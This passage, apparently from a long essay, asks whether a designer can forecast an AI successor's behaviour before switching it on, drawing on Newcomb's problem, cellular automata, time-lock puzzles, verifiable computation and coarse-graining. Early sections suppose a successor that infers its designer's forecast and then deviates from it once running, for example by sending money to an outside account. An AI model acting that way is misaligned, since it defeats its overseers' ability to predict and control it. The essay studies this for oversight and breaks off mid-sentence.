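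In the version known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box before choosing. Whatever it finds, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this reasoning, so it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent that always took only the closed box would have got $1,000,000.

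*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The predictor is right in both versions. One side searches without a length limit but can use only the axioms of arithmetic. The other has the stronger axioms of set theory but considers only proofs up to a certain length. If the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search, it can prove that it will take only the closed box if and only if the predictor proves that it will, so it takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. With the roles reversed, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

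The stronger agent could get the million by deciding to take one box before it works out what the predictor did. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent choose a general policy early, after a little calculation, and then follow it. This handles the problem correctly, although the post calls the method "just a dirty trick".

An agent can also benefit from being predictable when somebody might threaten it. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a blackmailer simulates an agent before deciding whether to threaten it. Once threatened, the agent loses 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses. But the blackmailer makes no threat if the simulated agent refuses, so an agent that would refuse loses nothing.

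A designer could try to use the same incentive by switching on only successors it can forecast. This gives a successor a reason to be predictable only if the forecast depends on what the successor would do. A predictor that always left the closed box empty would give the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The incentive may also disappear once the successor is running. The designer has already made its decision, just as the predictor has already filled the box, so a successor that reconsiders then may lose nothing by deviating from the forecast.

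### When a reacting successor stays predictable

A forecast can remain correct if the successor can't learn it in time. A successor with the forecaster's code and data can recompute a hidden forecast, so the designer has to withhold something the calculation depends on, such as private test results, or make the calculation too long for the successor to reproduce before it must act.

Acting on a forecast can also reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and proves the insurer wrong. Similarly, if a designer switches on only successors that it expects never to send money to an outside account, a successor can infer the forecast from having been switched on.

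The forecast doesn't need to be hidden from a successor that does the same thing whatever the forecast is. The adding machine is one such successor, and so is the chooser for whom surprise adds only 2 to options worth 10 and 7. That chooser takes the first option even if the predictor expects it, because surprise raises the second only to 9.

If the successor does react, the designer needs a forecast that stays true after the successor reacts to it. A deterministic successor can react to a yes-or-no forecast in only four ways. If it always says yes or always says no, one of the two forecasts is correct. If it copies the forecast, both are correct, and the designer decides what the successor will do by choosing which one to give it. If it does the opposite of the forecast, neither is correct. But without a shortcut, the designer has to run the successor in full twice, once with each forecast,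 to find out which way it reacts.

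## Are there processes that nobody can forecast except step by step?

A designer without a shortcut has to run the successor to find out what it will do. Nobody knows a shortcut for some very simple programs, including some cellular automata. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as grids of cells that all change at once, where each cell's next value depends only on nearby cells.

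In the simplest cellular automata, the cells form a row and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule lists eight next values, one for each combination, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight listed values form in binary.

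| Cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules look about equally simple. Starting from a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, they produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
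| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. A new cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right of it is 1. The starting 1 therefore reaches a cell along paths that move one place left or right in each row, and the cell is 1 if the number of paths is odd. The number of paths to row n with exactly k moves to the left is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k of the n moves. These paths all end n − 2k places to the right of the centre, so the cell there is C(n, k) modulo 2. In row 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so only the two end cells are 1.

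A theorem of Édouard Lucas from 1878 implies that C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one, so nobody has to calculate the coefficient itself, which can have hundreds of digits. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary and 40 is 0000101000. 1,000 has a 1 in both places where 40 has one, so in row 1,000 the cell 920 places right of the centre is 1. This check takes ten comparisons, while running the rule takes about a million cell updates.

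Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. If the three cells above are p, q and r, the new cell is the remainder of p + q + r + qr after division by 2. Without the product qr, this would be rule 150, which also has a shortcut. Wolfram explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that the nth cell of the column next to rule 150's centre depends only on whether n ends in an odd or an even number of zeros when n is written in binary. In rule 30, the effects of different cells don't simply add up, because of the product.

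Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that most complicated-looking processes have no shortcut, and argued for this at length in *A New Kind of Science* in 2002. He calls processes without a shortcut computationally irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* interprets this more cautiously, to mean that in general nobody knows a shortcut.

### The prize question about rule 30

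In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column. One is whether computing the column's nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule as far as that cell takes on the order of n² cell updates. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page by the independent research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

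The evidence against a shortcut for computing Rule 30's center column is mostly that people have looked for one and failed. The column's first billion cells contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. Wolfram tried many statistical tests and some neural networks on the column and found nothing to exploit. But a sequence can look random and still let you skip ahead. The binary digits of π look random, yet in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit without computing the earlier ones, although it still takes at least on the order of n steps.

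A lookup table can reduce the work. Any 18 neighbouring cells determine the middle 6 cells six rows later, so a program can compute the result once for each of the 262,144 combinations and store it. Each look-up then replaces 36 cell updates, so reaching row one million takes about a thirty-sixth of the work on a machine that can look up an entry in one step. Longer runs justify larger tables, but the gain grows only roughly in proportion to (log n)², where n is the number of rows.

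Cells near the edges of the pattern are also easy to forecast. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats, so the remainder when the row number is divided by the diagonal's period determines the cell. But the 54th diagonal takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat, and the centre column crosses a new diagonal in every row. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes each diagonal by a list of terms. Given that list, computing a cell far down a fixed diagonal takes only about log n steps. Making the list requires additional computation, and the full lists grow from 105 terms for the 20th diagonal to 64,939 for the 44th.

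If the centre column ever became periodic, the nth cell would be easy to compute for every large n. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest case by proving that no column ever settles on a single value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. Periods of two or more remain open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts by showing that a finite automaton that reads the binary digits of n, last digit first, needs at least 8,191 states to give the right centre cell for every n. By comparison, four states are enough for the column next to rule 150's centre.

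None of this comes close to proving a lower bound of n steps. Wolfram remarks that almost all known lower bounds for explicit problems are just the time needed to read the question. For n = 1,000,000, that means reading 20 binary digits, while running the rule takes hundreds of billions of updates. The minimum computation needed could be anywhere between the two.

### What exactly does "irreducible" mean?

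Zwirn and Delahaye reject the obvious definition of an irreducible process, which is that the only way to find its nth state is to go through every earlier state exactly. They consider this too restrictive. For example, a program could compute each row of rule 30 with the 0s and 1s swapped, then swap them back in the last row. It would do all the work of running the rule without writing down any of the earlier rows.

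One could instead require only that no method be faster than going through all the states. But a process can come close to meeting this requirement even if a program can skip the earlier states. Suppose that the nth value of some function takes 2ⁿ steps to compute directly, without computing the earlier values. Computing those as well only doubles the work, because 2 + 4 + 8 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ adds up to slightly less than 2ⁿ. A program that skipped them would therefore save only about half the work.

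Zwirn and Delahaye therefore compare every program with an enumerating program, which produces states 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. A program approximates an enumerating program if, while computing state n, it produces data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and one fixed conversion program can turn each rᵢ into state i in far fewer steps than the fastest enumerating program takes per state on average. A process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for every n, approximates an enumerating program.

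This condition is still slightly too strict. Row n of rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, so swapping its 0s and 1s back takes about 2n steps. The fastest enumerating program also averages on the order of n steps per row. The conversion therefore doesn't take far fewer steps, and a program that produces the same rows with 0s and 1s swapped would count as a different method. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) uses a looser condition, which allows a conversion to take as many steps as computing an average state, up to a constant factor.

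Their theorem is that if a process is irreducible, no program can find its nth state faster than the fastest enumerating program by more than a constant factor. The proof starts from the fact that any program that finds the nth state of such a process approximates an enumerating program. Adding a conversion each time the program writes down one of the rᵢ turns it into an enumerating program and adds little to its running time. The converted program can't be faster than the fastest enumerating program, so the original can't be much faster either.

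The theorem doesn't show that anything is irreducible. In 2023, Zwirn still described proving that any irreducible function exists as an open problem. The 2011 paper lists candidates that include rules 30 and 110, but at least two others on the list have shortcuts. One is 2ⁿ written in base ten. Nine squarings and five doublings reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰, skipping most of the smaller powers. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn notes the same about powers of 3. The other is the nth prime. Methods known since the nineteenth century count the primes below a limit without finding each one, and modern versions find the nth prime in far fewer than n steps when n is large.

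### Must a correct forecast contain the process?

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, set speed aside. They imagine a cook, John, who remembers his late Canadian wife one morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, a machine scanned John and his apartment, and a computer in a locked safe began to simulate them. The simulation is a forecast if it finishes before breakfast; otherwise it only reproduces what John did.

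Lloyd explained the feeling of free will by how long prediction takes, but Krumm and Müller argue that this timing can't determine whether John really chose freely. They think it depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his memory of his wife to predict the omelette correctly. If every successful simulation has to contain a counterpart of that memory, one can reasonably call John's own thoughts the source of his choice.

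They call this property computational sourcehood and conjecture that it is typical, meaning that every universal machine has to simulate most programs step by step to get their outputs. If so, any exact forecast of a typical successor, however slow, would amount to running a copy of it.

The conjecture can't hold for every program. Suppose a program computes an enormous prime and then halts without printing anything. A universal machine could have a special instruction to recognise this program and halt at once. It could do the same for infinitely many versions of the program that differ only in states they never use. Krumm and Müller therefore limit the claim to a "sufficiently diverse" set of programs, but they don't define that phrase.

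It is harder to say when one machine contains another's steps. A natural test is whether some simple procedure can read the program's current state from the universal machine's memory. Krumm and Müller describe two machines for which the test gives the wrong result:

- A clock does nothing but count. If it has reached 500, the reading procedure can simulate the program for 500 steps and return the result. The clock then passes the test for every program, although the procedure did all the work. This is possible even if the procedure may take only linear time.
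- An encrypting machine simulates the program faithfully but scrambles nearly all of the simulated memory that it isn't using at that moment. It does go through the program's steps, but no simple procedure can read them.

In the last version of the conjecture, the reading procedure doesn't have to be simple, but it must preserve structure, so any small change in the program's state must correspond to a small change in the universal machine's state. This seems to exclude the clock. But the conjecture lacks a satisfactory definition of a small change, so it is not yet precise enough to prove or refute.

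### Do more processors help?

A designer with no shortcut might still get an answer sooner by using many processors. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, but 512 processors adding in pairs need only ten rounds. With one processor per cell, a cellular automaton can compute each row in a single round, so t rows take t rounds instead of about t² separate updates. It is harder to determine whether more processors could compute t rows in fewer than t rounds.

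Theorists write P for the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log n, where n is the input size. A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A way to solve one P-complete problem in so few rounds would therefore give a way to solve everything in P that quickly. Most theorists think this is impossible, which would mean that P and NC differ, but that is a conjecture.

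Finding the value of a given cell in rule 110 after t rows is P-complete, if t counts towards the size of the input. Matthew Cook proved that the rule, whose outputs for the eight possible neighbourhoods are 01101110, can run any program from a suitable starting row. But his encoding could need exponentially more rows than the program had steps, which left open the possibility that runs of moderate length were easy to forecast in parallel. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved P-completeness by finding an encoding in which the number of rows is only polynomial in the number of steps.

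This is good evidence that no number of processors can reduce a trillion rows to a few thousand rounds for every starting row. P-completeness doesn't rule out a smaller reduction, such as a method that takes √t rounds for t rows, which would compute a trillion rows in a million rounds. It is also a worst-case result, so particular starting rows can be easy.

A weaker claim about rule 110 doesn't depend on any conjecture. Zwirn and Delahaye use the time hierarchy theorem to show that no method can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about (log n)² on all its inputs. Rule 110 runs programs less efficiently, so the same argument shows only that any method that is right about every starting row must take at least some fixed power of t steps on some of them, and that power may be small.

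Wolfram suspects that rule 30 can run any program, but nobody has proved it. Even if it can, that wouldn't settle the prize question, because the centre column comes from one particular starting row.

### Leaping ahead in the Game of Life

A process that can run any program can still have shortcuts on many inputs. John Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns look chaotic for thousands of steps, but others are regular, such as a glider gun, which sends out a small moving pattern every 30 steps.

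In 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that uses repetition to skip ahead. A cell can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, so nothing outside an 8-by-8 block can reach its central 4-by-4 block within two steps. Hashlife computes the centre's state two steps later, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8-by-8 block occurs again anywhere in the grid.

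Hashlife then builds larger leaps from smaller ones. To advance the centre of a 16-by-16 block by four steps, it divides the block into nine overlapping 8-by-8 blocks and looks up the centre of each after two steps. These nine centres form a 12-by-12 area. Hashlife divides that area into four overlapping 8-by-8 blocks and looks up their centres after another two steps. These four centres together form the central 8-by-8 block after four steps. Each time the side of the block doubles, the length of the leap also doubles, and a new block takes only 13 look-ups.

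After 40 doublings from a 4-by-4 block, Hashlife covers 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, in a single leap. If a pattern is so repetitive that only 100 different blocks of each size occur, the whole leap takes about 52,000 look-ups. But if the blocks rarely repeat, Hashlife fills its memory with results it never reuses, and ordinary simulation is faster. The Game of Life can also run any program, so the hierarchy theorem rules out a version of Hashlife that leaps far ahead on every pattern.

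If a successor often repeated the same calculation on the same data, a designer could save work in the same way, even without knowing about the repetition in advance.

### A shortcut that only the designer has

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the time-lock puzzle, a process with a secret shortcut. It is meant to keep a message unreadable for a set period, perhaps years. To find the key, a solver takes a starting number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a number N, and repeats this t times.

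With a starting number of 2, N = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. (The remainders here soon repeat, which is a shortcut in itself. With an N of several hundred digits, nobody expects to see a repeat.)

Starting with 2 and squaring ten times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the remainder after division by 77 without doing the ten squarings. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, and by Euler's theorem, 2⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 after division by 77. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, 2 to the power 1,024 leaves the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16.

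In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle with a 617-digit N and about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A team with specialised hardware also solved it that year, in about two months. Both had to do all the squarings, but Rivest could find the answer with a few thousand multiplications because he had chosen the factors of N.

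A successor's code could contain the number 77 but not its factors, 7 and 11. A designer who chose those factors can forecast the result at once, while an outsider with a complete copy of the code has to run it or find the factors. The designer's advantage comes from knowing how the program was made, and a designer who found the successor by trial and error may not know that.

Nobody has proved that an outsider needs all the squarings. An outsider who could factor large numbers quickly could solve the puzzle faster, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. A shortcut that doesn't need the factors could also exist. The table compares the claim that outsiders need every squaring with the other claims about missing shortcuts.

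| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A method that is right about every starting row of rule 110 needs at least a fixed power of t steps on some of them | Proved |
| Extra processors can't reduce t rows of rule 110 to a power of log t rounds | Follows if P and NC differ, which is a conjecture |
| The nth centre cell of rule 30 takes at least on the order of n steps | Open |
| Some function is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense | Open |
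| Universal machines simulate most programs step by step | Conjectured, but not yet precisely stated |
| Repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone without the factors | Conjectured |

The one proved claim is about methods that must handle every starting row. The hierarchy theorems also show that some individual sequences have no substantial shortcut, but only for sequences constructed to be hard.

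### Checking a run without repeating it

Once someone has run a program, other people may be able to check the result with little computation. In 2018 Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined a verifiable delay function, which takes a set number of steps to compute, even with many processors, but has an output that anyone can check quickly. Benjamin Wesolowski found a quick way to check the result of repeated squaring in the same year.

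Suppose a solver announces 16 as the result of the ten squarings above. The checker picks a random prime, say 7. Dividing 1,024 by 7 gives 146 with remainder 2. The solver sends the remainder when 2¹⁴⁶ is divided by 77, which is 53. The checker computes 53⁷ × 2² and divides it by 77. The remainder is 16, as it should be, because 146 × 7 + 2 = 1,024.

For Rivest's 80 trillion squarings, this kind of check would take several hundred multiplications. The solver announces the result before learning the prime. Cryptographers also conjecture that a solver with a wrong result couldn't then find a number that passes the check, provided nobody knows the factors of N. Anyone who knew them could skip the delay and forge the evidence for a wrong result.

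Short proofs can do something similar for any program. The prover runs the program and records every step in a long table. A single wrong step among a trillion can change the result, and checking a few random entries would almost certainly miss it. The prover therefore encodes the table so that any wrong step spoils a large share of the encoded version. If an error spoils at least 10% of the positions, a checker who tests 200 random positions will miss it less than once in a billion tries.

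The prover must not be able to change the table after learning which positions the checker will test. Joe Kilian in 1992 and Silvio Micali in 1994 showed how the prover can commit to the whole table by publishing a short fingerprint of it. The checker's work then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

Pérez-Acle doubted whether every correct verdict has a short proof, but that doubt was about proofs that can never be wrong. With these methods, convincing proofs of false results exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computing. This assumes the fingerprint is secure, which nobody has proved.

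Making such a proof takes more computation than the run itself, so it saves work only if enough people want to check the result. Suppose a run takes a trillion steps, its proof takes 100 trillion and each check takes a million. If 1,000 people would otherwise repeat the run, the proof cuts the total work to about a tenth. One party could run a successor on an isolated computer and publish the result with a proof. Everyone else could then check what the successor did in that run before anyone switched it on outside.

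## What can be forecast cheaply by leaving out detail?

A short proof lets other people check a run with little computation, but someone still has to do the run. A designer who needs less than the exact output may be able to avoid the run by sorting the successor's detailed states into groups and following only the groups. Physicists call this coarse-graining. For example, they can describe the air in a room by its pressure and temperature without following individual molecules.

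*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) gives an example with traffic. Rule 184, another of the 256 elementary cellular automata, is a crude model of a one-lane road, where a 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty space. In each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise stays put.

Suppose a forecaster divides the road into blocks of two cells and records only how many cars each block holds. The record doesn't show which cell a lone car is in. Even so, the counts for a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's count two steps later, so the forecaster can track traffic jams exactly without tracking individual cars.

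The same two physicists had stated the condition for an exact forecast of this kind in an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). In slightly different notation, it is

> P(fᵀ(a)) = g(P(a)) for every state a.

Here a is the detailed state of the whole system, and f is the rule that gives its next state, so fᵀ(a) is the state after T steps. P replaces every block with the name of its group, and g is a simpler rule that works on groups alone. The left side runs the detailed system for T steps and then groups the result, while the right side groups first and then runs the simpler system for one step. In the traffic example, T is 2 and P counts the cars in each block.

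If the two sides are equal for every state, no error builds up, however long the run. But the reduction in computation may be modest. With blocks of two, the simpler system has half as many cells and takes half as many steps, so it needs a quarter of the updates. The reduction is much larger if the simpler system also has a shortcut.

### How rule 146 turns into rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld consider it potentially irreducible. They found that its blocks of three cells follow rule 128, which is trivial.

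| Cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grouping P turns the block 111 into 1 and the other seven blocks into 0. This works because, under rule 146, three neighbouring 1s can only come from five neighbouring 1s. A cell becomes 1 only if it has 111, 100 or 001 above it. If the first of the three has 001 above it, the second has 010 or 011 above it and becomes 0. If the first has 100 above it, the second must have 001 above it to become 1, and then the third becomes 0. So the first must have 111 above it, and then the other two must as well.

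Those five 1s require seven 1s one step earlier, and those seven require nine one step before that. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were 111 at the start, so the blocks follow rule 128.

Blocks of two don't work with this kind of grouping. The cells 100001 and 000000 both group into three 0s, but 100001 becomes 1001 and then 11, which counts as 1, while 000000 ends as 00, which counts as 0.

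Rule 128 has an easy shortcut because a solid run of 1s loses one cell at each end in every step. The same is true of runs of three or more under rule 146. If the longest run of 1s in the starting row has 1,001 cells, there will be three neighbouring 1s somewhere in the row through step 499, but not after that. You can work this out from one scan of the starting row, but the scan doesn't show where the shorter runs will be, and they make up the whole random-looking part of the pattern.

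### Relevant and irrelevant detail

A grouping can leave out two kinds of detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail irrelevant if it makes no difference to the system's long-run behaviour. In rule 146, for example, they found two pairs of six-cell blocks where swapping one member of a pair for the other has effects that die out within a few steps. Merging each pair leaves 62 kinds of block instead of 64. The merged system can still do everything the original does in the long run, so it is about as complex.

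The reduction to rule 128 discards relevant detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld swapped one block for another that also counts as 0, and the difference between the two runs spread without limit. The forecast stays correct because the difference never changes whether a block counts as 0 or 1. A grouping can turn a complex system into a simple one only by discarding relevant detail, so the simple system can't be used to answer many questions about the original.

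A correct grouping of states can achieve little, as with rule 110, which can run any program. Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 64 states of a six-cell block to 63, and the 4,096 states of a twelve-cell block to 2,965. Both reductions discard only irrelevant detail, so forecasting the reduced system is still as hard as forecasting rule 110.

They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. No row can produce the pattern 01010 under rule 110, so it can occur only in the starting row. If P turns 01010 into a 1 and every other block of five into a 0, all the groups are 0 after the starting row. The forecast is right for every starting row and for all time, but it only rules out 01010 after the start. A designer would find that valuable if 01010 stood for sending money to an outside account. But the rule determines which patterns are impossible, so the designer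 has to hope that the right one is among them.

A system that can run any program may still have a part that is easy to forecast. In an example from the 2004 paper, each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves only rule 128, which is easy to forecast. Similarly, if a successor runs users' code in one part and a separate timer in another, a designer can forecast the timer without knowing anything about the code.

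### How many systems have a grouping?

Israeli and Goldenfeld found groupings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. This count includes every grouping that merges anything at all, even reductions to rule 0, so it is less impressive than it looks. They found no groupings for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped. They didn't know whether they had failed on these rules because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason.

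Rule 30 is the subject of the prize question. Rule 154 behaves quite regularly even though it has no known grouping, so the lack of a known grouping doesn't mean that a system is hard to forecast.

The high success rate still needs explaining, since the condition has to hold for every combination of blocks. With blocks of two cells and two groups, about a third of the elementary rules have a valid grouping. Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried random automata whose cells have four possible values, as a block of two does, and only about one in 16 million had a valid grouping.

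Their explanation is that the rules for blocks are far from random. For blocks of four cells, a table of what each combination of three blocks produces has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits. The eight bits of the original rule determine all of them, so the table is full of regularities, and it becomes more regular as the blocks get larger. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore expect almost every cellular automaton to have a grouping at a large enough scale. They have experiments but no proof, and in some of those experiments they only looked for patterns that can't occur, which again gives rule 0.

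### What it costs to find a grouping

Someone has to find the grouping before a forecaster can use it. A block of four cells has 16 possible contents, and a two-valued grouping assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible groupings. Excluding the two that put everything in one group leaves 65,534. Testing one of them can require checking all 4,096 combinations of three neighbouring blocks.

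| Cells per block | Possible contents | Two-valued groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,294 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-valued grouping for blocks of up to four cells. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow reached blocks of seven on a laptop by assigning groups one at a time and giving up as soon as a contradiction appeared.

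For example, they tested whether blocks of two under rule 196 follow rule 192. Suppose the search has put 00 in group 0 and 01 in group 1. Under rule 196, the cells 000100 become 01 after two steps, which is group 1. But the three blocks 00, 01 and 00 are in groups 0, 1 and 0, and rule 192 turns 010 into 0, not 1. So the search can reject all four groupings that put 00 in group 0 and 01 in group 1, without deciding where 10 and 11 go.

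For blocks of four, this reduced the total work from 16.7 billion comparisons to about 80 million. Each additional cell per block still made the search take about ten times as long. The search found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the 16 rules that had failed before.

A good first guess can matter more than the search method. In one search with blocks of seven, assigning groups in two standard orders took 1,353,000 and 241,000 comparisons. Song and Grochow needed only 60 when they happened to start with the block 1010101. A designer who knows why the successor works may be able to make such a guess, much as Rivest could skip the squarings because he knew the factors.

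The search also has to succeed only once, because a valid grouping works for every starting state and any length of run. But the elementary rules are tiny, and nobody could try all the groupings of a successor with even a hundred bits of memory. Song and Grochow leave open whether some brute-force search is unavoidable in general.

### Does irreducibility rule out rough forecasts?

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that irreducibility rules out only predictions held to the strictest standards. Wolfram never defined the term exactly, so the paper goes through several possible meanings.

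If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it means only that no single method works for every program and every input. Several methods together could still cover a large share of cases.

A claim about how running times grow applies only to long enough runs. For example, two of Tabatabaei Ghomi's programs count a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. The first does 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. The second takes a number of steps proportional to n but does more work per generation, so the first is faster until about the tenth generation.

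When a problem belongs to a class with no known fast way to find the exact answer, an approximation may be quick to compute. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest tour of 100 towns, but fast methods can find a fairly short one.

Scientists count successful forecasts as predictions even though these forecasts rely on noisy measurements and reach only a limited time ahead. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that a process can be irreducible and still be predictable enough for practical purposes.

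Some philosophers hold that a phenomenon is emergent if no observer could predict it except by simulation. Mark Bedau, who defends this view, specified in 2008 that he meant accurate and complete prediction. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that every physical system would then count as emergent, because nobody predicts any of them perfectly. Zwirn still defended a version of the view in 2023, arguing that irreducibility makes emergence objective, with no need to mention an observer.

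Tabatabaei Ghomi's answer to Bedau is convincing for storms but much less so for programs. Nobody can measure a storm exactly, but a designer has the successor's exact code and can sometimes forecast its output to the last digit, as with the adding machine. Perfect prediction is therefore a reasonable standard for programs, and some decisions require it because they depend on a single bit.

The argument also doesn't show that a rough forecast is available. Tabatabaei Ghomi writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view, and cites the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, which gives almost no information. Nobody has found even an uninformative reduction like this for rule 30. Rough forecasts also fail for some families of problems constructed to be hard, where no fast program does noticeably better than a coin flip.

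*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the gas obeys the simple law pV = nRT. The example shows that such variables sometimes exist, but gives no reason to expect them in every program.

### Following ranges instead of values

An exact grouping fails if two states in the same group lead to different groups. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, avoids this problem by tracking a set that must contain every state the program can reach but may contain others. The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest values each variable could have.

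Take a program that runs a loop a trillion times:

```
x = 0
repeat 1,000,000,000,000 times:
    if x is at most 98, add 2 to x
    otherwise, set x to 0
```

A forecaster can find limits for x in four passes over the code:

1. At the start, x is 0. One round makes it 2, so x can be anywhere from 0 to 2.
2. The upper limit has grown. Instead of watching it grow to 4, 6 and so on, the forecaster assumes that it could grow forever, so x is 0 or more.
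3. The forecaster applies one round to that range. If x is at most 98, the result is between 2 and 100. Otherwise it is 0. Together with the starting value, this gives a range from 0 to 100.
4. One round from anywhere between 0 and 100 again gives a result between 0 and 100.

Since no round takes x out of the range, x stays between 0 and 100 for a trillion rounds, or any other number of rounds. The same four passes would also cover every run in which a user chose a starting value from 0 to 100. Some non-halting proofs for Busy Beaver machines work in a similar way.

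The range doesn't show that x is always even, so a forecaster that knows only the range can't rule out 51. If x = 51 were a forbidden state, the forecaster would have to report a possible violation, which would be a false alarm. It could avoid this by also recording whether x is even or odd. Zero is even, and so is any even number plus 2, so one pass over the loop shows that x never becomes odd.

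Neither record gives the final value of x, but we can find it with a different shortcut because the values repeat every 51 rounds. A trillion leaves remainder 13 when divided by 51, so the final value is the same as the value after 13 rounds, which is 26.

Ranges also lose the connections between variables. Suppose x is between 0 and 100 and the program sets y to 100 − x. Then x + y is always 100, but the separate ranges of x and y show only that the sum is between 0 and 200. Recording more connections makes the forecast more precise but slows the analysis.

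*Abstract Interpretation*, an online overview of the method, explains that no tool can always finish, catch every violation and avoid every false alarm. This limit follows from the halting problem. A tool that allows false alarms can do the first two, so it can be much faster than the program it checks without contradicting Pérez-Acle's lower bound.

It raises fewer false alarms when its records suit the program better. Engineers have built tools that raise few or none for particular kinds of program and property. In 2003, one of these tools, Astrée, showed that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, could not cause errors such as a division by zero. Its developers had adapted it to that kind of software. On an unfamiliar successor, a similar tool might correctly answer "possibly" to every question, which wouldn't help with the forecast.

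With exact coarse-graining, the designer can answer only questions for which the successor's valid groupings preserve the necessary information. Abstract interpretation lets the designer choose the question but may not give a definite answer.

### Levels that predict themselves

Some higher-level descriptions of a system leave out only details that would not help predict their own future values. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares them to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons in the chip are doing.

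Their test compares two forecasts of the higher level. Let X be the detailed state and Z the group it belongs to. The higher level is informationally closed if

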